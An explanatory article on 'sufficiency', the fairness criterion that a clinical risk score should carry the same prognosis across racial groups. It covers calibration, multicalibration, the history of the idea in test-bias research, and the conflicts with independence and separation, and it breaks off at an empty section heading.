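# Sufficiency in clinical risk scores: whether the same score means the same prognosis across racial groups

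## What does it mean for the same score to carry the same prognosis?

A clinical risk score summarizes what a doctor knows about a patient as a number that indicates what is likely to happen next. Some scores are predicted probabilities, such as a 15% risk of dying within ten years. Others are point totals from a checklist, or measurements such as the volume of air a patient can blow out in one breath. Doctors use these scores to help decide who gets a drug, an operation or a place on a transplant list.

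*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators take the patient's race as an input. Since 2019, medical societies have removed race from several of them, including equations for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fracture because they judged the loss of accuracy unfair to underserved patients. Whether or not a tool uses race, one can ask if a Black patient and a White patient with the same score have the same prognosis. If they do at every value of the score, the score satisfies a criterion that statisticians call sufficiency.

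### Score, outcome and group

Suppose a doctor enters a 60-year-old woman's age, blood pressure and smoking history into a calculator, which gives her a 15% risk of death within ten years. That 15% is her score, S. The outcome, Y, is whether she dies within those ten years. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership across which patients are compared, in this case the race written in her medical record. Her group also has a base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. If 195 of every 1,000 people in her group die within ten years, the base rate is 19.5%. Her score can differ from the base rate because it estimates the risk for people with an age, blood pressure and smoking history like hers, rather than for the whole group.

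Whether a score is sufficient depends on the choice of both the score S and the outcome Y. In lung function testing, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe it, the score can be the raw volume of air, or that volume relative to what a formula predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The outcome can be breathlessness, a hospital admission or death. A score might therefore be sufficient for death but not for hospital admission in the same patients.

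Race here is a social category, and datasets record it in different ways. The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), which published widely used lung function formulas in 2012, pooled data from laboratories around the world. Some participants reported their own race, using categories that are now out of date. Investigators assigned race to others, at some sites giving everyone the same label. When Adibi and Sadatsafavi applied the GLI formulas to a US national health survey, they had to place Hispanic participants in the "White" category because the formulas have no Hispanic one. "Black" and "White" may therefore not refer to the same groups of people in different datasets, so a finding about sufficiency is specific to the labels used.

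### The definition, for three kinds of outcome

In words, sufficiency means that once you know the score, knowing the patient's race tells you nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

$$Y \perp A \mid S,$$

which reads "Y is independent of A given S". Written out, P(Y | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group a, at each score s. The statement also works backwards: among patients with the same score, learning who died and who lived gives no clue to anyone's race.

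What this amounts to in practice depends on the kind of outcome.

For a yes/no outcome, it means equal event rates at each score. Among all patients with a score of 15%, the share who die within ten years has to be the same in every group. It does not have to be 15%. If 20% of them die in both groups, the score is wrong about the risk but equally wrong for everybody, and sufficiency holds. (Calibration within groups, the subject of the next section, adds the condition that the number be right.)

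For a measured outcome, such as how much lung capacity a patient loses per year, sufficiency requires the whole distribution of outcomes to be the same in both groups at each score. Researchers often require only equal averages, which is a weaker condition. Suppose patients with a certain score lose an average of 40 millilitres a year in both groups, but nearly everyone in group 1 loses between 30 and 50, while half of group 2 loses nothing and the other half loses 80. The same score then carries a different prognosis in each group, which matters to a doctor deciding how soon to see a patient again.

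Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, make this objection to average-based measures and show the effect in a simulation. They drew 1,000 artificial cases and made a mock score for each by adding random noise to the true outcome. In one run, the spread of the noise differed between groups. They estimated how much the outcome helps to guess a case's group once the score is known, on a scale from 0, where it does not help, to 1, where score and outcome together identify the group with certainty. The estimate was 0.26 in the run with unequal noise and roughly zero in the run without any built-in difference.

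For yes/no outcomes, the event rate determines the whole distribution, so two groups with the same average also have the same distribution. That may be why so much writing on fairness doesn't discuss the difference between averages and distributions. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues note in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (2022) that most of the machine learning literature deals with yes/no problems, and that measured outcomes need different criteria.

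The third kind of outcome is the time to an event, usually death. Here sufficiency means equal survival curves. If T is the time from the test to death, then P(T > t | S = s, A = a), the chance of still being alive at time t, has to match between the groups for every t. This is a stricter condition than equal ten-year risk. For example, 15% of the patients with a given score might die within ten years in each of two groups, but in one group most of those deaths might come in the first two years. The groups would then have the same ten-year risk but different survival curves. When the curves match, the hazard ratio between the groups at that score (the death rate in one divided by the death rate in the other, at any moment of follow-up) is 1 throughout.

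Survival data are also incomplete, because studies end and patients drop out. If a patient leaves the study alive after six years, the researcher knows only that T is longer than six years. Statisticians call such a patient censored. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair Predictions* that excluding these patients, or treating them as if the event never happened, leads to significant bias. If one group drops out more often than the other, mishandled censoring can create an apparent difference in prognosis where none exists, or hide a real one. Wang and colleagues also observe that fairness for time-to-event outcomes has received little attention. This gap matters in medicine because prognosis often means survival.

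### A worked example

Suppose a score has three levels, and the ten-year risk of death at each level is the same in both groups: 5% at the low level, 15% at the middle and 40% at the high. In group 1, 60% of patients are at the low level, 30% at the middle and 10% at the high. In group 2, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| Score level | Risk of death, both groups | Group 1: patients | Group 1: deaths | Group 2: patients | Group 2: deaths |
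|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| Middle | 15% | 300 | 45 | 400 | 60 |
| High | 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| All levels | | 1,000 | 115 | 1,000 | 195 |

The base rates are 11.5% and 19.5%, so group 2 dies at about 1.7 times the rate of group 1. A doctor who knew only a patient's group would be right to worry more about someone from group 2. Sufficiency still holds exactly, because race adds no information about a patient's risk once the score is known. The woman with a score of 15% is at the middle level, and her risk is 15% whichever group she belongs to.

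Knowing whether a patient at the middle level died also doesn't help predict the patient's group. Group 2 accounts for 57% of the patients at that level (400 of 700), 57% of the deaths (60 of 105) and 57% of the survivors (340 of 595).

A score can carry the same prognosis in both groups even if the groups have different scores overall, and unequal death rates don't necessarily mean the score is faulty. Similar scores across groups would satisfy a different criterion, independence, which this score fails because the two groups are distributed differently across its levels.

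Merging score levels can also easily break the property, even though the patients and their outcomes stay the same. If a hospital combines the low and middle levels into one category called "not high", that category has 75 deaths among 900 patients in group 1 (8.3%) and 75 among 700 in group 2 (10.7%). The rates now differ because race helps predict which of the two original levels a patient came from. If the hospital merges all three levels, everyone gets the same score, and the death rates at that score are the base rates, 11.5% and 19.5%. A score has the property only if it already contains all the information race provides about the outcome, and rounding the score can remove some of that information.

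### Why a clinician would want it

Sufficiency is useful in practice because it lets a doctor interpret a score without knowing the patient's race. If it fails, a score of 15% might mean a true risk of 12% in one group and 20% in the other, and a doctor who treats everyone above a fixed score will in effect use a different risk threshold for each group. A doctor who knows about the problem will start to interpret the same score differently depending on the patient's race. Writing about risk scores in general, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, think sufficiency matters most where the decision maker sees both the score and the group, because a failure there invites people to handle identical scores differently. Doctors very often see both the score and the patient's race.

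Interpreting a score by race also requires assigning every patient to one of a few racial categories, which is unnecessary if the score satisfies sufficiency. The 2012 GLI formulas had four named groups and a fifth, "Other", for people of mixed origin or from none of the four. The values for "Other" were an average of those for the four named groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 22% to 43% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves in the available categories.

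A score that carries the same prognosis in both groups also keeps its meaning when the mix of patients changes. In the worked example, the death rate at the middle level is 15% whether nine in ten of a hospital's patients come from group 1 or from group 2. If that level instead meant 12% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, the death rate would be 12.8% in the first hospital and 19.2% in the second, and a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the score meant.

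### Where the criterion came from

The idea comes from educational testing and predates its name. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and federally funded institutions, and people soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the new law. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defines a test as biased against a group if predictions made from it are consistently too low for the group's members, and biased in their favour if the predictions are consistently too high. In the terms used here, S is the admission test score, Y is the student's later college grades, and A is race. The test is unbiased by this definition if the same straight line predicts grades from scores without consistent error in either group.

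Cleary tried this on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) at three colleges. She found no significant difference between the lines for Black and White students at the two eastern colleges. The lines did differ at the third, in the southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of this research, add that later, larger studies also found overprediction. They report that Cleary got her data on race from an admissions office, a list of Black students kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs, so the trouble with race labels dates back to the beginning of the criterion. Later writers usually cite the journal article, Cleary's *Test Bias* (1968). By 1973, a review of the field, Flaugher's *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, called her criterion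 the "traditional model".

In 1971 Richard Darlington restated the criterion with correlations. If the partial correlation between race and grades, holding the test score fixed, is zero, then

$$\rho_{AS} = \frac{\rho_{AY}}{\rho_{SY}},$$

where each ρ is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The formula has an odd consequence, which Hutchinson and Mitchell draw out: the worse the test predicts grades, the more strongly its scores have to correlate with race in order to pass. Say race and grades correlate at 0.2. A test that correlates with grades at 0.5 then needs a correlation of 0.4 with race, and a test that correlates with grades at less than 0.2 cannot pass at all, since no correlation exceeds 1. This is less perverse than it looks. If race predicts the outcome, a weak score can make race redundant only by carrying most of the same information itself.

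Neither version is exactly equivalent to sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell show that they coincide with it when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when one of them is a race label with two values. In the worked example, the risks at the three levels (5%, 15% and 40%) are identical in both groups. But if the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and a separate straight line is fitted to each group, the fitted risk rises by 15 percentage points per level in group 1 and by 17.5 in group 2, reaching 34% and 37% at the top level. In a large enough sample, comparing the regression lines would show a difference between the groups. The lines differ only because the true risks do not lie on a straight line and the two groups are distributed differently across the levels.

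Einhorn and Bass came closer, also in 1971, by requiring the probability of success to be equal across groups for people exactly at the cutoff score, which is sufficiency at a single value of S. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered requiring equal success rates across groups among people above the cutoff and equal failure rates among those below it. Hutchinson and Mitchell class this condition as equivalent to sufficiency for the decision to accept or reject, rather than for the score behind it. Work on these definitions then mostly stopped, because nobody could say which to prefer. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same criteria again about forty years later. The name "sufficiency" comes from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, and means that the score is sufficient for predicting the outcome without information about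 race.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi write that physicians had "essentially discovered" sufficiency long before machine learning researchers formalized it. The earliest clinical study they name is from 2012, when Burney and Hooper compared death rates in Black and White Americans with the same measured lung volume. That study addresses the same question as sufficiency, and it predates the textbook, which came out as a finished book in 2023. But "long before" overstates the gap, since Hutchinson and Mitchell were already using the term in 2018. The claim also holds only if the history of fairness research begins with machine learning. Cleary was comparing outcomes at equal scores across racial groups in 1966, and Petersen and Novick had a formal version of sufficiency in 1976.

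It looks more like a second, probably independent, discovery. Adibi and Sadatsafavi reviewed seven documents in which medical societies revised or removed race in their algorithms, and found that none used the vocabulary of fairness research or cited its main papers. They were looking for machine learning papers, so it is unknown whether any of the physicians had read Cleary.

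## How is sufficiency related to calibration, and which models have it?

Calibration within groups is a slightly stronger condition than sufficiency. Among patients with a predicted risk of r, sufficiency requires the outcome rate to be the same in every group, and calibration also requires that rate to equal r. The two conditions are so close that writers often use one word for both. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) uses "group calibration" to mean sufficiency in its abstract and distinguishes the two in a later footnote.

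### From calibration to sufficiency and back

In symbols, calibration within groups means that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = r, A = a) = r$$

for every score r and every group a. The right-hand side does not contain a, so the event rate at each score is the same in every group. For a yes/no outcome that is all sufficiency requires, so calibration within groups implies sufficiency.

A score can be sufficient without being calibrated. In the three-level score from the previous section, the risks were 5%, 15% and 40% in both groups. Suppose the calculator prints 10%, 20% and 50% for those levels. The score is still sufficient, because each printed number corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but it is miscalibrated, because patients with a printed 20%, for example, have a risk of 15%. A doctor who gives a drug to everyone above 18% would mistakenly treat the whole middle level in both groups.

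A single correction table that replaces 10% with 5%, 20% with 15% and 50% with 40% fixes this for all patients. Such a table exists for any sufficient score. It replaces each score s with P(Y = 1 | S = s), which is the same in every racial group, so the correction doesn't depend on the patient's race. If a score isn't sufficient, the correction has to depend on race.

Relabelling a score preserves sufficiency as long as it doesn't merge levels with different risks, but a treatment threshold does merge them. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* points out that even true probabilities, which are perfectly calibrated in every group, generally stop being sufficient once a single threshold divides them into two categories.

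### Scores that are not probabilities

A lung volume of 2.5 litres or a z-score of −2 is not a predicted risk, so calibration can't be assessed until someone assigns a risk to each value. Sufficiency applies directly, because it only requires comparing patients with the same score. If volume is sufficient for ten-year mortality, a single curve converts litres into risk for both groups.

Converting lung volume from litres to z-scores can change whether the score is sufficient, because the reference equation also takes age, sex and height, and sometimes race. A small woman of 80 and a tall man of 30 can both blow 2.5 litres and have very different z-scores, so the patients who share a z-score are not the same patients who share a volume. Changing litres to millilitres doesn't affect sufficiency, because the same patients still share a score.

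Among patients of the same age, sex and height, the same race-neutral z-score always corresponds to the same volume, while the same race-specific z-score corresponds to a different volume in each racial group. Both scores can be sufficient for these patients only if the difference between those volumes is unrelated to prognosis.

### Why the true risk is sufficient

Let X stand for the inputs to a model, such as age, blood pressure and smoking history. Suppose the model's score is exactly the true risk given those inputs and race, S = E[Y | X, A]. (With the outcome coded as 1 or 0, the expected value E is a probability.) Then

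$$E[Y \mid S, A] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X, A] \mid S, A\,\big] = E[S \mid S, A] = S.$$

The first step averages in two stages, first over patients with the same inputs and race, then over the combinations of inputs that lead to the same score. By the tower rule, this gives the same answer as averaging everyone at once. The second step replaces the inner average with S, which it equals by assumption. Among patients who all have the score S, the average score is S, so the event rate at each score equals the score in every group. The model is therefore calibrated within groups, and so sufficient.

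If the model leaves race out, the score is S = E[Y | X]. The first step still holds, but the second requires that race add nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known, so that E[Y | X, A] = E[Y | X]. This can happen because the inputs already measure whatever makes the groups differ, or because they reveal the patient's race.

Liu and colleagues show that the proof also works for any coarser summary of the inputs, provided the model still has race, so it doesn't show that the model predicts well. In the three-level example, a model with race as its only input would give everyone in group 1 a risk of 11.5% and everyone in group 2 a risk of 19.5%. It would be perfectly calibrated in both groups but useless for telling one patient from another within a group. For a measured outcome, such as yearly loss of lung capacity, the proof shows only that the average outcomes match, which is weaker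 than sufficiency.

### A race-blind model that fails

Suppose a model has one input, whether the patient's blood pressure is normal or high. High blood pressure is equally common in both groups, but group 2 has twice group 1's risk at either level because of factors the model doesn't include.

| Blood pressure | Patients in each group | Deaths, group 1 | Deaths, group 2 | Race-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
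| Normal | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) | 7.5% |
| High | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) | 15% |

The race-blind score is the best prediction anyone can make from blood pressure alone. It is also calibrated in the population as a whole. Of the 1,200 patients with a score of 7.5%, 90 die, and of the 800 with a score of 15%, 120 die. But patients with a score of 15% have a risk of 10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, so good calibration overall does not show that a score is calibrated within groups.

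A model that also uses race gives scores of 5%, 10% and 20%. The patients who score 10% are those in group 1 with high blood pressure and those in group 2 with normal blood pressure, and one in ten of each set dies.

More data or a cleverer formula would not rescue the race-blind model. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if the inputs reveal less about race than the outcome does, no score computed from those inputs can be sufficient. They measure "reveal" by mutual information, which is zero when two variables are unrelated and grows as one tells more about the other. The reason is that a sufficient score has to carry at least as much information about race as the outcome carries, and a score can't carry more than its inputs. Darlington's formula had the same consequence for correlations. In the table, blood pressure reveals nothing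 about a patient's group while death does reveal something, so sufficiency is out of reach until the model gets another input. (The theorem works in one direction only. Inputs that reveal plenty about race can still miss the part that matters for the outcome.)

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) compared predicted with observed rates of diabetes for models with and without race. The model without race significantly underestimated how often members of racial minorities had diabetes, while predictions from the model with race largely matched observed rates across groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) also compares race-blind and race-aware diabetes models, and finds the largest disparity between Asian and White patients. The average benefit of adding race was nevertheless small. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*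 puts it at 0.015 of the cost of a screening per person, or $1.50 if a screening costs $100.

### How close ordinary training comes

No real model equals the true risk. A developer chooses a family of formulas, and software finds the one with the lowest average loss on past patients. Loss is a penalty for predictions far from the outcome, such as the square loss, (S − Y)². This procedure does not require equal treatment of groups. Liu and colleagues call it unconstrained learning and study how far the resulting model can be from sufficiency.

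They measure the distance by two averages over all patients:

$$\text{suf} = E\,\big|\,E[Y \mid S] - E[Y \mid S, A]\,\big|, \qquad \text{cal} = E\,\big|\,S - E[Y \mid S, A]\,\big|.$$

The sufficiency gap, suf, is how far the event rate in a patient's own group lies from the rate among everyone with the same score. The calibration gap, cal, is how far it lies from the score itself. The theorem of Liu and colleagues for yes/no outcomes is

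$$\max\{\text{suf}, \text{cal}\} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{L(S) - L^*}{\kappa}}.$$

Here L(S) is the average loss of the score in the whole population, and L* is the average loss of the true risk given the inputs and race. Their difference is the excess loss. The constant κ depends on the loss function.

The loss must meet three conditions. It must grow at least as fast as κ times the squared distance between prediction and outcome. It must be a Bregman divergence, a type of loss for which the best single prediction for a set of patients is their average outcome. And a small change to the true risk must not lower the average loss. The square loss meets all three with κ = 1. The logistic loss, the usual choice for yes/no outcomes, meets them with κ = 2/log 2 (about 2.9) if its logarithms are to base 2. It doesn't matter how the developer arrived at the score or whether race was an input.

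Despite that last point, race-blind models are not safe, because L* is the loss of a model that uses race. For the square loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from limited data, and the second from a family of formulas too simple to fit the true pattern. Both can shrink towards zero with more patients and a more flexible model. The third is the variance of the true risk between groups among patients with the same inputs, which no amount of data on those inputs can remove.

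In the blood pressure example, only this third part is present, and it equals 0.001375. The bound then allows an average gap of up to 14.8 percentage points, well above the actual gap of 3.5 points (2.5 for patients with normal blood pressure and 5 for those with high). Under the square loss, an intermediate step of the proof limits the calibration gap to 3.7 points, because it doesn't include the factor of 4. The calibration and sufficiency gaps are equal here because the score is calibrated overall.

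Because of the square root, a small excess loss can accompany large gaps. The race-blind model has an average loss of 0.0926 and the race-aware one 0.0913, a difference of about 1.5%. A developer comparing them on overall accuracy might well consider them equally good, even though group 2 has twice the risk of group 1 at each race-blind score. A better proof could not remove the square root, because Liu and colleagues construct a case in which, with n patients in the training data, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/n while both gaps shrink no faster than 1/√n.

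Small groups get a weaker guarantee. For a single group the bound is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{L(S) - L^*}{P(A = a)\,\kappa}},$$

so for a group that makes up 4% of patients the multiplier in front of the square root of (L(S) − L*)/κ is 10. And nobody can use either formula to certify a clinical score, because L* depends on the true risks, which are unknown. The theorem explains why well-fitted models tend towards sufficiency. Whether a particular score has got there is a matter for testing.

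Liu and colleagues ran experiments on two datasets, neither of them medical. The Adult dataset has 14 features for 48,842 people, and the outcome was an income above $50,000. The other dataset has 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the outcome was reoffending within two years. They trained logistic regressions on 80% of the data and plotted the rate of the outcome in each tenth of the score. On the Adult data, the scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for Black and White people. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups still overlapped in every tenth. The results were roughly the same for groups defined by age, education or hours worked, and for race and sex combined.

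They then deliberately made the models worse by using fewer training examples, fewer features or tighter limits on the model's weights. The loss and the sufficiency gap both rose. As training examples increased towards 10,000, the gap by race approached zero. The theorem predicts this pattern. However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two rates are equal, and whether a model can satisfy sufficiency without the group variable depends on how much that variable adds to the other features. It apparently added little to the prediction of income in these data. Race added a good deal in the diabetes models, and leaving it out noticeably affected sufficiency.

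### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for each race and each sex and still underestimate the risk for Black women. Suppose 400 patients have a score of 15%, with 100 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and that 20 Black women, 20 White men, 10 Black men and 10 White women die. The death rate is then 15% among Black patients, White patients, women and men, but 20% among Black women.

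*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger condition, multicalibration, to rule this out. It applies to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A score is calibrated on a group up to α if, after setting aside at most a share α of the group's members, the average true risk of the rest at each predicted value v is within α of v. The score is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection. If the collection includes the racial groups and α is zero, a multicalibrated score is calibrated within each racial group and therefore satisfies sufficiency. If α is positive, the racial groups' average risks at a given score can differ by up to 2α, not counting the patients set aside.

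The collection can be very large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider every group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as any combination of four attributes, whether or not race is one of them. Requiring calibration for all these groups rules out some models that are calibrated by race alone. In the blood pressure example, a model that gives everyone in group 2 the group's average risk of 14% is calibrated for that group. But it fails if the collection includes group 2 patients with high blood pressure, because their risk is 20%.

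Their algorithm starts from any set of predictions and looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions by the error and repeats until no violations remain. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true risks overall, so the process has to stop. For the same reason, the final score loses little accuracy, and its squared error exceeds that of the best model in any chosen comparison set by less than 6α.

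Researchers disagree about whether models need a separate multicalibration step after ordinary training. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical argument, similar to that of Liu and colleagues, that ordinary training can be enough. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On tabular data, the kind most clinical scores use, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. They did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and large image and language models. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports experiments in which minimizing the loss often did not produce multicalibration,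 but a further correction did. The results of Hansen and colleagues seem the better guide for a conventional clinical score, but they cover only the groups the researchers defined.

Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), the number of patients required grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated overall error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many patients. Earlier methods that reached this rate randomized their predictions, so two patients with identical records could get different scores. Noarov and Roth's method reaches it without randomization.

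Most of this theory assumes that the inputs contain everything group membership reveals about the outcome. Benger and Ligett point out that this assumption can fail when a developer removes race from the data. The original definition also covers only yes/no outcomes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes later extensions to measured outcomes, including features of the distribution beyond the average, and to survival times.

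## How does sufficiency differ from independence and separation?

A risk score can be sufficient, meaning that the same score implies the same prognosis in every racial group, and still fail two other criteria for comparing groups, independence and separation. If the groups have different base rates, a sufficient score always fails independence, and it also fails separation unless it predicts the outcome perfectly.

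### Three questions about one score

Independence concerns who gets high scores. It requires the score to have the same distribution in every group,

$$S \perp A,$$

so that P(S > s | A = a) is the same for every group a at every value s. The outcome plays no part, so a researcher can check independence as soon as patients have their scores. Race-specific z-scores come close to it among healthy people, because the reference equation sets each group's average to zero.

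Separation concerns the scores that people with a known outcome had received. In symbols,

$$S \perp A \mid Y.$$

Separation requires the scores to have the same distribution in every racial group among patients who died, and the same must hold among patients who lived. If the outcome is a time to death, the score distributions must match across groups among patients who die at each time t.

Sufficiency concerns what a score predicts about a patient's outcome. A doctor with a new patient knows the score but not the outcome, so she can use sufficiency, while separation describes her patients only once their outcomes are known.

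A hospital using the three-level score from the first section, with risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, might flag everyone at the top level for extra care. The true positive rate is then the proportion flagged among patients who die, and the false positive rate is the proportion flagged among patients who survive.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
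| Deaths among flagged patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| True positive rate | 40 of 115 (34.8%) | 120 of 195 (61.5%) |
| False positive rate | 60 of 885 (6.8%) | 180 of 805 (22.4%) |

A flag means a 40% risk of death in both groups, as sufficiency requires. Independence fails because the hospital flags three times as many patients in group 2. Separation fails because both error rates differ, and each group has grounds for complaint. Survivors in group 2 were over three times as likely as survivors in group 1 to get care they turned out not to need. In group 1, the hospital missed nearly two thirds of the patients who died.

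Any single cutoff applied to everyone flags equal shares of each group if the score satisfies independence, and gives each group equal error rates if the score satisfies separation. More generally, Benger and Ligett prove that further processing of a score cannot increase its deviation from separation. It can increase the deviation from sufficiency, as merging levels did in the first section. The death rates among flagged patients are equal here only because everyone at the top level has the same risk.

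### The identity behind the error rates

The modern debate about these criteria began with COMPAS, a score used in courts to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that, because the groups reoffended at different rates, a label that was equally accurate for both had to produce unequal error rates.

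The argument needs only a count of flagged patients. Take a group of N patients with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The flag correctly picks out TPR × pN patients who have the event and wrongly picks out FPR × (1 − p)N who don't. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the event, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives

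$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

In the example, PPV is 40% in both groups, so the middle factor is 1.5. The identity gives 0.1299 × 1.5 × 0.3478 = 0.0678 for group 1 and 0.2422 × 1.5 × 0.6154 = 0.2236 for group 2. These match the false positive rates in the table.

Once PPV is the same in both groups, the base rate fixes the ratio of FPR to TPR. Here the ratio is 0.19 in group 1 and 0.36 in group 2. The hospital could equalize one of the two error rates by flagging different patients, but not both. (There is an exception if everyone above the cutoff has the event, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.)

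In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that the score was approximately sufficient and that PPV was equal at cutoffs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

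### Sufficiency and independence

A group's base rate is the average of its event rates at each score, weighted by how many of its members have that score:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_s P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a)\,P(S=s \mid A=a).$$

Under sufficiency, the first factor in the sum, the outcome rate at each score, is the same for every group. Under independence, the second factor, the proportion of the group with each score, is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. For a continuous score, an integral replaces the sum. The same argument works for measured outcomes and survival times, so two groups with different survival curves cannot have the same distribution of a sufficient score. Even a score that predicts the outcome perfectly violates independence when the outcome's distribution differs between groups, because the score has the same distribution as the outcome.

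Suppose the hospital can treat 400 patients and decides to flag 200 from each group. In group 1 it would flag all 100 patients at the top level and 100 from the middle level. In group 2 it would flag 200 of the 300 at the top level. As a result, 100 patients in group 1 with a 15% risk would get extra care, while 100 patients in group 2 with a 40% risk would not.

### Sufficiency and separation

The conflict with separation is easiest to see in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Bayes' rule gives the odds of death for a patient in group a with score s:

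$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s, a)}{P(Y=0 \mid s, a)} = \frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\cdot\frac{P(s \mid Y=1, a)}{P(s \mid Y=0, a)}.$$

The odds start at the group's base rate, p_a, and the score then raises or lowers them. Under sufficiency, the left-hand side is the same for both groups. Under separation, the last factor is also the same, because scores have the same distribution in both groups among patients who died, and likewise among patients who lived. If at least one score is shared by some patients who die and others who live, neither quantity is zero or infinite at that score, and dividing the left-hand side by the last factor shows that the base rates are equal. If there is no such score, all patients with the same score have the same outcome, so the score predicts death perfectly.

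In the three-level example, the middle score of 15% raises the estimated risk for a patient in group 1 from the base rate of 11.5%, and lowers it for a patient in group 2 from 19.5%. That score is therefore more common among the dead than among survivors in group 1 (39.1% against 28.8%), but less common in group 2 (30.8% against 42.2%). Patients with different base rates can have the same risk after scoring only if the score changes their risk by different amounts, which violates separation.

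The proof covers yes/no outcomes. For outcomes with more than two values, the conflict holds if every combination of group, score and outcome can occur. Benger and Ligett note that, without this condition, sufficiency and separation are sometimes compatible in less trivial cases. Suppose the outcome has three values: no hospital admission, admission followed by recovery, and admission followed by death. A score predicts admission perfectly but does not help predict which admitted patients will recover, and the death rate among admitted patients is the same in both groups. This score satisfies sufficiency and separation even if one group has twice as many admissions. Real scores are unlikely to avoid the conflict this way, because they would have to predict admission perfectly.

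### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Full separation might seem too much to ask, since it requires entire distributions to match. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a conflict that involves only averages. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class: people who have the event get the same average score in both groups;
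- balance for the negative class: people who don't have the event get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. It applies however the score is produced, whether by software or by a doctor's judgement.

The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

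$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

For each group, this equation describes a straight line in x and y. Both lines pass through the point x = 0, y = 1, and they meet only there if the base rates differ. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups, so the point (x, y) must be where the lines meet. Everyone who has the event then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the three-level example, patients who die have an average score of 21.1% in group 1 and 29.6% in group 2. Among survivors, the averages are 10.3% and 17.0%.

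Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry, and a test that estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. If the test is imperfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher average estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher average estimates than carriers of the other. They point out that this applies to risk estimates in general, not just in medicine.

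### What a tolerance allows

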